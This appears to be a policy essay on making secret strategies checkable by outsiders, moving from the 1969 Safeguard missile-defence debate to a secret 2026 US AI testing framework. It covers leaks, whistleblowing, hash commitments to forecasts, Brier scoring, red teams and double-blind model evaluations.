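A critic can sometimes show that a plan would fail even if the planners are right about their equipment. In March 1969 President Nixon announced Safeguard, a system of radars and interceptor missiles. Its main purpose was to protect the Minuteman nuclear missiles in their hardened underground silos, so that the United States could still retaliate after a Soviet first strike.

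The physicist Herbert York opposed the planned anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system. In *York Testifies on ABM*, York (1969) told a House subcommittee that the interceptors were useless without their radars, that the first two phases would include very few radars, and that these were "an order of magnitude softer" than the silos they were supposed to protect. The Soviets could therefore use small, inaccurate warheads to destroy the radars or use up the interceptors, then moments later strike the silos unopposed with their large, accurate ones.

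Some rough physics shows how much the softness matters. Close to a nuclear explosion, the peak pressure is approximately proportional to

*W* / *r*³,

where *W* is the warhead's explosive power and *r* is the distance. If a radar fails at a tenth of the pressure that destroys a silo, a warhead with a tenth of the power can destroy it from the same distance. A warhead of equal power can land about 2.2 times as far away, since 2.2 is roughly the cube root of 10.

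York also pointed out that Safeguard had to fire at the right second after years of waiting, with only minutes of warning, but never on a false alarm or without approval from the highest authority. Any change that made the trigger more sensitive would make a false or unauthorized launch harder to prevent.

The official reply mostly avoided these points. According to *Advice and Dissent*, a 1974 book by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel, the Pentagon's research director, John Foster, said a committee of scientists had reported that the equipment would do the job. Sidney Drell, who had served on the committee, denied that it had made the recommendations Foster described.

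Defense Secretary Melvin Laird had meanwhile promised the Senate a list of independent scientists who supported Safeguard. Senators invited four of the people on it. One declined because his opinions would be "dangerously unqualified". The other three testified in favour but didn't try to rebut the technical objections. Two of them, Edward Teller and Eugene Wigner, saw the system as a step towards a shield for the whole population, which Nixon had explicitly ruled out.

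People with full access came to agree with York about the radars. According to PSAC (1970), a White House summary of their advice, a panel of the president's science advisers argued in January 1970 that Safeguard's components were inferior to designs with many more radars for each silo. The extra radars would probably be cheaper to build, and the system would no longer depend on so few.

York was not a typical outsider, since he had run a nuclear weapons laboratory and then held Foster's job at the Pentagon. Critics also did worse when their case depended on exact numbers. Time's *An ABM Primer* reported Foster's calculation that a Soviet attack could destroy about 95% of the silos and leave 50 of the 1,000 missiles. George Rathjens, a critic at MIT, thought about a quarter would survive. In 1971 a committee of the Operations Research Society of America found errors in Rathjens's work and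 largely sided with a supporter of Safeguard. Some scientists considered the committee biased, but York's argument was safer either way, because it needed only a comparison between radars and silos and would have held despite a fairly large mistake about either.

The critics had an effect, but they were not the only influence. Senator Edmund Muskie cited "an impressive array of scientific skepticism" when he explained his doubts in the Congressional Record. That August the Senate split evenly on an amendment to stop Safeguard, and the vice president broke the tie. Nixon had wanted twelve sites, but the Army finished only one and shut it in 1976. The National Security Archive gives domestic and foreign policy as reasons for the cutbacks, and a 1972 treaty with the Soviet Union had set strict limits on missile defences.

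An earlier version called Sentinel ran into trouble even faster, because people in the suburbs didn't want nuclear warheads near their homes. *Stopping Sentinel*, another chapter of Primack and von Hippel's book, describes how scientists informed these residents and helped them organise. A Pentagon official later said he would have moved the sites away from the cities if he had foreseen the outcry.

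### AI assumptions that outsiders can test

Outsiders can challenge some assumptions in an AI strategy the same way. Probasco and colleagues found a request for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once. Suppose another country planned a swarm of 80 armed drones and promised that an officer would judge every strike. If each judgement takes 20 seconds and the drones all reach their targets within two minutes, one officer can judge only six strikes. The plan needs at least 14 officers, slower drones or a weaker promise, and a critic can work this out without secret information about the drones.

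York's point about triggers applies to any AI system meant to retaliate against a cyberattack within seconds but never against the wrong computer. Outsiders can also work out the most a government could gain by delaying a powerful closed model. If criminals can download an equally capable open model four months later, the delay gives defenders at most four months.

Outsiders can challenge technical claims much more easily than estimates of how far a rival's secret programme lags behind or how its leaders would react to sabotage. For example, an engineer could compare the Iraqi tubes that David Albright wrote about in 2002 with what a centrifuge needs.

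### Companies and allies as stand-ins for the public

Some outsiders see secrets because the government needs their help. *Secrecy Surrogates* (Deeks, 2020) gives them that name and argues that technology companies, foreign allies, and state and local governments can check the executive when the public can't. They often know more about a threat than Congress or the courts do, or control the systems under attack, and they can object privately without exposing secrets. In Trump's first term, for example, several allies resisted more than a year of American pressure to keep the Chinese company Huawei's equipment out of their phone networks.

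Deeks acknowledges that surrogates have power only while the executive needs their cooperation. She also found few public cases of states or cities directly challenging secret work on elections or cyberattacks.

The companies consulted about the voluntary framework for testing AI models are a good test of her idea. Three developers commented on a draft, and *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Meta, Microsoft and various smaller companies also attended the briefing on 4 August. These companies understand the models better than anyone, and the government needs them to volunteer. Industry complaints had already helped to shorten the government's early access under the June order.

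But the companies also want contracts and approvals. After June's restrictions on Anthropic, a company has good reason to keep its objections private if the same officials will review its next model. No participating company appears to have published the framework or said publicly what is wrong with it.

Developers' commercial interests would also lead them to catch some mistakes and ignore others. A developer will complain if the secret benchmark wrongly flags its harmless model, because it loses sales, but it gains if the benchmark wrongly clears a dangerous one. A competitor might want to object but presumably can't see the score. Developers also have strong reasons to fight a long review and little reason to insist that smaller rivals get to read the rules.

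The "trusted partners" that receive models early might be better surrogates on this point. A bank or a power company can tell whether the flaws a model finds in its own network are real, and it doesn't profit when the government clears a dangerous model. In 2020 Deeks expected banks and utilities to become more useful as they gained experience, though she noted reports that some utilities neglected cybersecurity. These partners also need the government's approval to get a model early, so they may not want to complain either.

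Allies can do little until they see the rules. Axios reported in August that people outside the process would have to guess how the administration planned to apply the framework.

### Leaks and whistleblowers

An insider who thinks a secret strategy is wrong can report it through official channels. Under a 1998 law, an intelligence employee with an "urgent concern" can take it to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The agency's head then has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees.

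The law covers serious abuses, violations of law and false statements to Congress, but excludes differences of opinion about public policy. An analyst can use this channel to report that officials lied to Congress about an AI test, but probably not to object that an annex is far too optimistic about export controls.

Reporting is risky even for people who follow the rules. Deeks writes that whistleblowers often suffer retaliation although statutes forbid it. Intelligence employees generally can't sue over it and have to complain to an inspector general, whom the president can dismiss. Her example of a success is the 2019 complaint about President Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president, whose transcript officials had moved to a highly classified computer system. The acting intelligence director held the complaint back at first, but it reached Congress. In April 2020, Trump dismissed the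 inspector general who had handled it.

The law gives almost no protection to someone who goes to a reporter instead. The Espionage Act of 1917 makes it a crime to pass national defence information to people who aren't entitled to it, with no exception for disclosures in the public interest. In 2018 a court sentenced Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, to five years and three months in prison for sending a news site one report on Russian election hacking. Newspapers have more legal protection than their sources. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop them from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. British law also has no public interest defence for officials who leak secrets.

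An engineer at an AI company who leaks unclassified rules mainly risks losing her job and being sued for breaking a nondisclosure agreement. If the framework is classified, as the government claimed in October, she could also face prosecution. A California law passed in 2025 protects certain safety staff at large AI developers when they report catastrophic dangers to the authorities, but it doesn't cover tips to reporters. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an AI policy group, and its allies cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" about AI companies. They said whistleblower protections also deserved Congress's attention, but didn't include them in their minimum demands.

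Leaks are also a biased sample of what insiders know, because the people who leak usually want something. In the 1960s, leaks from the Defense Department described a second Soviet missile defence, spread across the routes that American missiles would fly. The leaks added to the pressure for an American missile defence, which the armed services wanted. The second Soviet system turned out to be designed to shoot down aircraft. Newspaper readers had no way to know whether other analysts already suspected this.

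The leaks about the voluntary framework mostly described what applies to companies, such as which models it covers and when to submit them. They did not include the score at which a model is considered too dangerous. Even the leaked terms are hard to interpret without the text. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took a line about limiting employees' access to mean that a company's own staff might have to stop using a model during the review. The line could equally refer to government employees, which would make it an ordinary security measure rather than a restriction on companies using their own unreleased models.

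### The campaign to publish the framework

On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to Trump asking him to release the framework. They included conservative-leaning groups such as Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, and consumer groups such as Public Citizen (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Americans for Responsible Innovation organised the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology. The signatories accepted that officials might have to withhold some portions, but argued that the government must disclose the standards and structure of the review. They said that sharing these only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models, and that Congress needed the text to write its own rules.

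Critics on the left and right separately made similar complaints. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the AI industry, said the public couldn't judge the quality of the benchmarks or see who was shaping the framework. At the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) argued in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* that testing is meant to reassure people, which a secret test can't do. He accepted that officials should hide details that could help an attacker, but saw no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging it. He said it would be better to have no framework than one that raises more questions than it answers. That goes too far, because a secret test can still find a flaw for the developer to fix. According to Forlini, the government worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before it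 let the company's models return in July.

Smaller companies had more practical worries. Semafor reported concern in the industry that firms left out of the briefing might not volunteer for a review they knew little about. Nolan found that even companies working with open models were unsure whether they could submit them. Some feared that customers would prefer closed models that looked "government-approved", although excluding open models could also help smaller developers by sparing them a review.

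The government barely answered any of this. The White House official said in August that officials needn't broadcast every unclassified document, which is true but doesn't explain why they withheld this one. The White House declined to comment to Axios and didn't reply when Semafor asked for its reasons. It told companies that it planned a public event to promote the framework. Its fullest explanation came almost three months later, in its letter refusing Protect Democracy's records request.

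Nearly all of these objections are to the secrecy. Critics could object to the content only where the June order or a leak gave them details. Based on the order, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations attacked the idea of "secret, voluntary rules", and Representative Lori Trahan argued that a civilian agency should be in charge. Others noticed from leaks that the framework seemed to leave out the Chinese open models that worry Washington most. Outsiders could not tell whether the threshold was too high or the tests too easy.

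The secrecy also helped hold the coalition together, because its members want different things from the framework. In a letter to Trump on 11 May, before the framework existed, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) welcomed the plan to screen models and wanted oversight to go beyond what developers volunteered. R Street's Adam Thierer worries about too much oversight, and told Semafor that the administration was heading for "de facto licensing", more burdensome than anything under Biden. Both could be describing the same seven pages, and if the White House published them, one of the two would probably have fewer objections.

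## Ways to make a secret strategy checkable

Critics of the voluntary framework asked the White House to publish it. Officials can also make a strategy easier to check while keeping some or all of it secret. Companies, universities and a few government offices already use most of the methods for doing this, although no government appears to have applied them to a whole AI strategy.

### Publishing the method and withholding the content

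A strategy contains reasoning as well as secrets. Officials can publish their assumptions, the questions they asked and the rule by which they will decide, and withhold their sources and targets. An invented secret strategy might read:

> According to an informant at the Northgate laboratory and messages from its chip supplier, the rival is 14 months behind us. We expect export controls to hold until 2030. We will test each new model for six months before the armed forces use it. If the gap falls below nine months, we will cut testing to two months and disable Northgate's data centre through its power supplier.

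The public version could read:

> We believe the rival is one to two years behind us, based on several kinds of evidence. We put the chance that export controls hold until 2030 at 70%. We will test each new model for six months before the armed forces use it, or for two months if the rival's lag falls below nine months. In that case the president will also consider measures that remain secret. We asked what would happen if smuggling doubled, and which faults a two-month test would miss.

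The public version keeps the informant, the intercepted messages and the planned attack secret. An economist can still argue that 70% is too high, and an engineer can list the faults that take longer than two months to find. The drafters also had to put a probability on their assumption about export controls, which they had not done in the secret version.

A rival that knows the nine-month threshold could also exaggerate its progress to make the other side field badly tested weapons. Officials who fear this could say publicly only that testing gets shorter as the lead shrinks, and show the exact threshold to a panel with security clearances.

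In November 2017, the White House published a charter setting out how agencies decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it for spying. The charter lists the agencies that take part and the factors they weigh, while the flaws themselves stay secret. Publishing it let critics point out that it exempts flaws covered by certain nondisclosure agreements. *The Good Operation* (2018), from Britain's Ministry of Defence, includes a checklist of questions for planning military operations. One of its ten headings covers whether planners have exposed their assumptions to "analytical tools or external challenge". Outsiders can criticise the questions, but they don't see the answers or any rule for choosing between options.

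Officials can cheat by publishing assumptions too vague to be proved wrong, such as "controls will remain broadly effective", or by publishing one rule and following another. An auditor with a clearance could read the published and classified versions and certify that they match.

### Sealed forecasts

An office that won't publish a forecast can still prove later what it predicted and when. It can do this with a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can in practice recover the text from the string or find two texts that produce the same string.

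To make a cryptographic commitment, the office writes its forecast, adds a long random number, and publishes the hash of the two together. Years later the office releases the text and the number, and anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one. Without the random number, a rival who suspected that the text was "They are *N* months behind" could hash that sentence for every *N* from 1 to 60 and look for a match.

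Anthropic used commitments in April 2026, when it announced that its Mythos model had found thousands of serious software flaws. More than 99% were still unpatched, so the company couldn't describe them safely. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, published hashes of some of the reports and attack programs, and promised to replace each hash with the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. They acknowledged that a commitment proves nothing about a file's contents, and that the file could even be empty. Similarly, sealing a forecast can prove its date and wording but not its quality.

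The easiest way to cheat is to seal many forecasts and open only the good ones. Five yes-or-no questions have 2⁵ = 32 possible sets of answers. An office that sealed all 32 separately could later open the one that got everything right and never mention the others. To prevent this, the office must commit to one complete set, under its own name, by a fixed date. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a contest for AI forecasters that works this way. Each entrant combines all its probabilities for a round with a random number and puts a single hash of the result on a public blockchain before the deadline.

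A single deadline also stops forecasters from changing tactics partway through. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, recalls that when he was leading a football prediction contest at his university, he switched to more cautious forecasts for the last few matches to protect his lead.

If an office publishes one hash for a whole set of forecasts, readers can't check its forecast about export controls unless it also reveals one that might expose an informant. The office can instead hash each forecast with its own random number, then publish a hash of the list of hashes. Later it can release the list and reveal only some of the forecasts, and readers can count how many stay secret. Someone with a clearance could score the secret ones. If nobody does, readers should count them as failures, because otherwise the office could hide its worst forecasts by claiming they are too sensitive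 to reveal.

If a computer can check a claim, its author can publish a zero-knowledge proof, which is better than a hash because it shows that the claim is true without showing why. In March 2026 Google used one to support its estimate of the resources a quantum attack on elliptic-curve encryption would need. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* says that third parties could verify the claim without learning sensitive details of the attack.

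The secret lasted about two months. Gidney (2026) explains in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that he had found a way to do a key step of the attack with a tenth of the resources, and that a researcher in France then matched the result by combining ideas from the group's earlier papers. Another researcher found bugs, since fixed, that could have made the proof-checking code accept a false proof. The method is also little use for most strategic claims, because no computer can verify what a rival's leaders intend.

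### Scoring the cleared team against outsiders

Suppose a team with security clearances and a team of outsiders answer the same four questions about events before the end of 2027 and seal their answers on the same day. Once the outcomes are known and the forecasts are opened, anyone can calculate each team's Brier score, which is its average squared error. A lower score is better.

| Event | Cleared team | Outsiders | Happened? | Squared error, cleared team | Squared error, outsiders |
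|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese model leads a named public benchmark | 20% | 30% | No | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| American prosecutors bring a new case over $100 million of smuggled AI chips | 90% | 60% | Yes | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| China restricts exports of its own AI models | 60% | 80% | Yes | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| China's army shows one soldier directing 1,000 drones | 30% | 10% | No | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| **Brier score** | | | | **0.075** | **0.075** |

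If the teams still tied after several hundred questions, the secret evidence might have added little to accuracy on questions of that kind, or it might have helped the cleared analysts match outsiders who were better forecasters. A fairer test of the evidence's value is to have the cleared analysts forecast before and after reading it, and measure how much their score improves.

Two teams that tie may also know different things. In the example, they made their large errors on different questions, and the average of their forecasts scores 0.064, better than either team. MacKay explains that a group's average forecast can't score worse than its members do on average. An official could therefore gain from consulting outsiders who forecast no better than her own staff.

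Four questions are far too few to compare the teams, because a single outcome can decide the result. If China's army had displayed its drones at the parade, the cleared team would have scored 0.175 and the outsiders 0.275.

Some algebra shows how many questions are enough. If the teams forecast *p* and *q*, and *o* is 1 or 0 depending on the outcome, the difference between their squared errors is

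(*p* − *o*)² − (*q* − *o*)² = (*p* − *q*)(*p* + *q* − 2*o*).

If two teams give an event probabilities *p* and *q*, the outcome can change the difference between their Brier scores by 2|*p* − *q*|, so the standard deviation of that difference is at most |*p* − *q*|. If their forecasts typically differ by 0.1, the standard deviation of the average difference over *N* independent questions is at most 0.1/√*N*. For 100 questions that is 0.01, so a difference in average Brier scores below about 0.02 could easily be luck.

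Finding a real difference reliably takes more questions. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that a contest needs about 350 forecasts for an 80% chance of detecting a true edge of 0.02 over the market price, and roughly four times as many for an edge of 0.01. In simulations for Metaculus' *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world*, a forecaster whose probabilities were off by 6.5 percentage points on average beat a perfect one about 24% of the time over 50 questions. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) used 202 questions, but in one of its comparisons it could reliably detect only an effect more than twice as large as the one it observed.

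All these figures apply only to independent questions, so a set of questions whose answers mostly depend on whether export controls hold would have to be larger.

The number of outside teams also matters, because the winner of a large contest may just be lucky. Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated a contest of 100 questions among 300 people whose typical errors ranged from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the very best never won. The best contestants all made nearly the same forecasts and got nearly the same score, while a few of the many weaker ones got lucky and beat them. The effect is weaker if nobody is close to perfect. Still, if a hundred think tanks enter and one beats the intelligence agencies, its win is poor evidence that it knows more than the agencies do. The organisers should name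 the outside team in advance, or use the average of all the outsiders' forecasts.

An intelligence office could collect the 350 forecasts needed in less than two years if it matched the Canadian unit that Mandel and Barnes studied, which produced about 220 a year. But a single AI strategy may depend on only ten forecasts, and several of those may not be checkable until 2030. Scores can therefore show whether the office that supplies the assumptions is usually reliable, but they can't show in time whether this particular strategy is right. The office could also raise its score by writing easy questions, which is a reason to let somebody else write them.

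### Organised dissent

A second team can challenge the plan before it takes effect. It receives the same evidence as the team that wrote the plan and writes its own assessment, and the decision-maker reads both. The British defence ministry's *Red Teaming Handbook* (third edition, Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre) recommends this practice for catching faulty judgements before they become fixed in decision-makers' minds.

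The 2016 report of the Chilcot inquiry into the Iraq war gave the ministry reason to take the subject seriously. It found, in the ministry's summary, a tendency to "groupthink" and insufficient challenge. *The Good Operation*, published eighteen months later, tells staff that they have a duty to invite and offer challenge, and warns them to worry when something is obviously wrong but nobody is questioning it.

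The guide at the back of the handbook has advice for people who raise a challenge and for those who receive one. Recipients should consider the challenge seriously, look for evidence from think tanks and universities, never sideline the person who raised it, and explain why if they reject it. This comes close to giving critics the influence that outsiders usually lack, but it is only guidance, and the ministry describes no penalty for a senior official who ignores it.

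The advice to challengers is more cautious. They should be polite, choose a good time, and prefer a private talk or a "gently probing" email to a confrontation in a big meeting. They should accept the final decision, and use the whistleblowing process only if someone has broken the rules on regularity or propriety. This is sensible advice for an analyst who wants to keep her job, but if she follows it, nobody else in the meeting may learn of her doubts.

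Outsiders can't easily tell whether the guide has changed anything. The ministry said in an answer on the website Parallel Parliament (*Question to the Ministry of Defence*) that it had introduced the guide across the department and set up training, but had no plans to publish further progress reports. Roberts wrote in *Virtuous Decision-Making in War*, for the defence think tank RUSI, that the handbook "merely scratches the surface" of Britain's problem.

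Many organisations assign somebody to play devil's advocate instead. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested how well this works in an experiment she describes in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Participants discussed how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each learned that two others also preferred a low sum, while a third person either agreed or argued for a high one. Some participants believed that this dissenter was sincere, and others that the experimenter had assigned the role. The researchers had written the dissenter's arguments beforehand, so they were the same in both cases.

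When the participants then listed their thoughts, those who had faced a devil's advocate tended to think of more reasons for the view they already held. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports a further experiment, which measured the quantity and quality of the solutions that groups produced and again found sincere dissent more useful. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, published in Behavioral Scientist, Nemeth suggests that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

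Role-play still has some value. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than groups using another formal method of disagreement, but they took longer. The experiment had no sincere dissenters for comparison. All this research involved short tasks among people with little at stake, whereas officials may have defended a strategy for years.

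The findings suggest choosing a second team from people who already doubt the plan. A department could ask its cleared staff anonymously whether they believe the plan's main assumption, then recruit from those who don't. But a team whose members all lean the same way can go wrong, as Team B did about Soviet weapons in 1976. Two small teams with opposite doubts would be safer, and each should write down in advance what evidence would change its mind.

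A department that wants only the appearance of challenge can give the second team half the evidence, or two days to read it. To rule this out without helping a rival much, a department could publish how many people were on the team, how long they had, whether they saw everything the authors saw, and how many of their objections it accepted.

### Reviewing material without taking it away

A secure reading room lets reviewers read a document but not take it away. In 2016, German members of parliament could read drafts of a planned trade agreement with the United States in a guarded room at the economics ministry, for two hours at a time and without their phones. Whoever runs the room can weaken the review by shortening visits, banning notes or keeping out experts who would understand the text.

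Longer access works better. From 2010 the Chinese company Huawei paid for a centre in the English town of Banbury, where staff with British security clearances examined the source code of its telecoms equipment. An oversight board led by a senior British cyber official published yearly reports. In 2019 the board said that the centre had found serious engineering defects and could give only limited assurance about security. The reviewers had also struggled to confirm that the code they read was the code running in British networks.

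A newer method lets a reviewer test something without seeing it. In 2026 Google DeepMind tried it on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller commercial models, with questions the company was not allowed to see. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure.

1. One party starts an "enclave", a protected area of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the owner of the machine can't read it.
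2. The chip signs a hash of the software that is running. Both parties check this against the software they agreed to use.
3. The developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads her questions. Each reviews the other's code. Either may black out parts of it, provided the system confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions that can't send data out.
4. When both have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to whoever they agreed should have it.

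AVERI, a non-profit that evaluates AI, ran questions that no model had processed before, about weapons, cyberattacks and other hazards. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate set about harmful content in a local context. Anthropic and UK AISI had tested the idea in a 2024 trial with only public material, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, the non-profit that develops the software.

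Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the 2026 pilot fell short of the full design. Some of Google's code was too hard to rewrite in open-source parts, so AVERI agreed to go ahead without being able to inspect all of it. Google's services also signed and verified the report stating which software was running. The evaluators therefore had to trust Google as the developer of the model, the owner of the computers and part of the checking process. The paper gives no score for the model, so the public has learned that such a test is possible but not how the model performed.

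In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026), Isaac, Messing and Lum expect double-blind evaluation to matter most for highly sensitive tests, such as those on cybersecurity or by government bodies. CAISI showed interest in March 2026 by signing a research agreement with OpenMined that covers tests in which the data, model or benchmark must stay confidential. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) gives national security as one possible reason for the confidentiality. There appears to be no public example of a classified test that used the method.

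An enclave could also check the forecasting record behind a strategy. Suppose an intelligence agency holds 400 old forecasts about rivals' AI. An outside statistician writes a program that computes their Brier score, the agency loads the forecasts, and the enclave releases only the score. She never reads a forecast, and the agency can't change her program. The agency could still leave out its 50 worst forecasts, but if it had published a hash of the full list when it made the forecasts, the program could check that none were missing.

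The parties would have to limit how many tests she runs. If she learned the average score for all 400 forecasts and then for 399 of them, she could calculate the score of the missing one and use it to work out what the agency had forecast.

### Costs and official objections

These methods need little extra computation. Trask and colleagues put the added computation for their enclave at under 5%, a figure they take from Nvidia, which makes the chips. They found that legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck. Producing a hash takes almost no effort. Writing 350 forecasts with clear outcomes, at half an hour each, would take one analyst a little over a month. A second team requires the most resources, because it needs several people with both clearances and knowledge of AI, and a government may not have enough of them even for the first team.

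Officials seem to have said little in public about why they don't use these methods. The closest thing to an insider's argument against them comes from Gidney, who now thinks his group should simply have published its attack. He argues that announcing a hidden solution draws people to the problem, that knowing a solution exists can help them find it, and that criminals and spies learn from the announcement whom to pressure for the secret.

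His argument applies well to a new attack on encryption. It is weaker for a strategy, because every rival already assumes that Washington has estimated its progress and would learn almost nothing more from a hash of the estimate. It does apply to a public list of sealed questions, because a laboratory that saw a question about itself on the list would know somebody was watching.

An official might also worry that a promise to publish a forecast in 2029 would bind her successor, who may still have an informant to protect. A scorer with a security clearance can grade the forecast without making it public. She might also fear that a poor score would be used against her office in the next budget fight. That fear is realistic, and it could push analysts towards safe questions or vague answers. An office could reduce the risk by showing its scores only to the congressional intelligence committees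 for the first two years, though the public would then have to trust the committees to complain if the scores were bad.

Lack of time is the most convincing objection in a crisis, when a minister may have hours to decide and a second team could not read the evidence in time. It is much less convincing for Trump's classified annex, which officials had 90 days to write.
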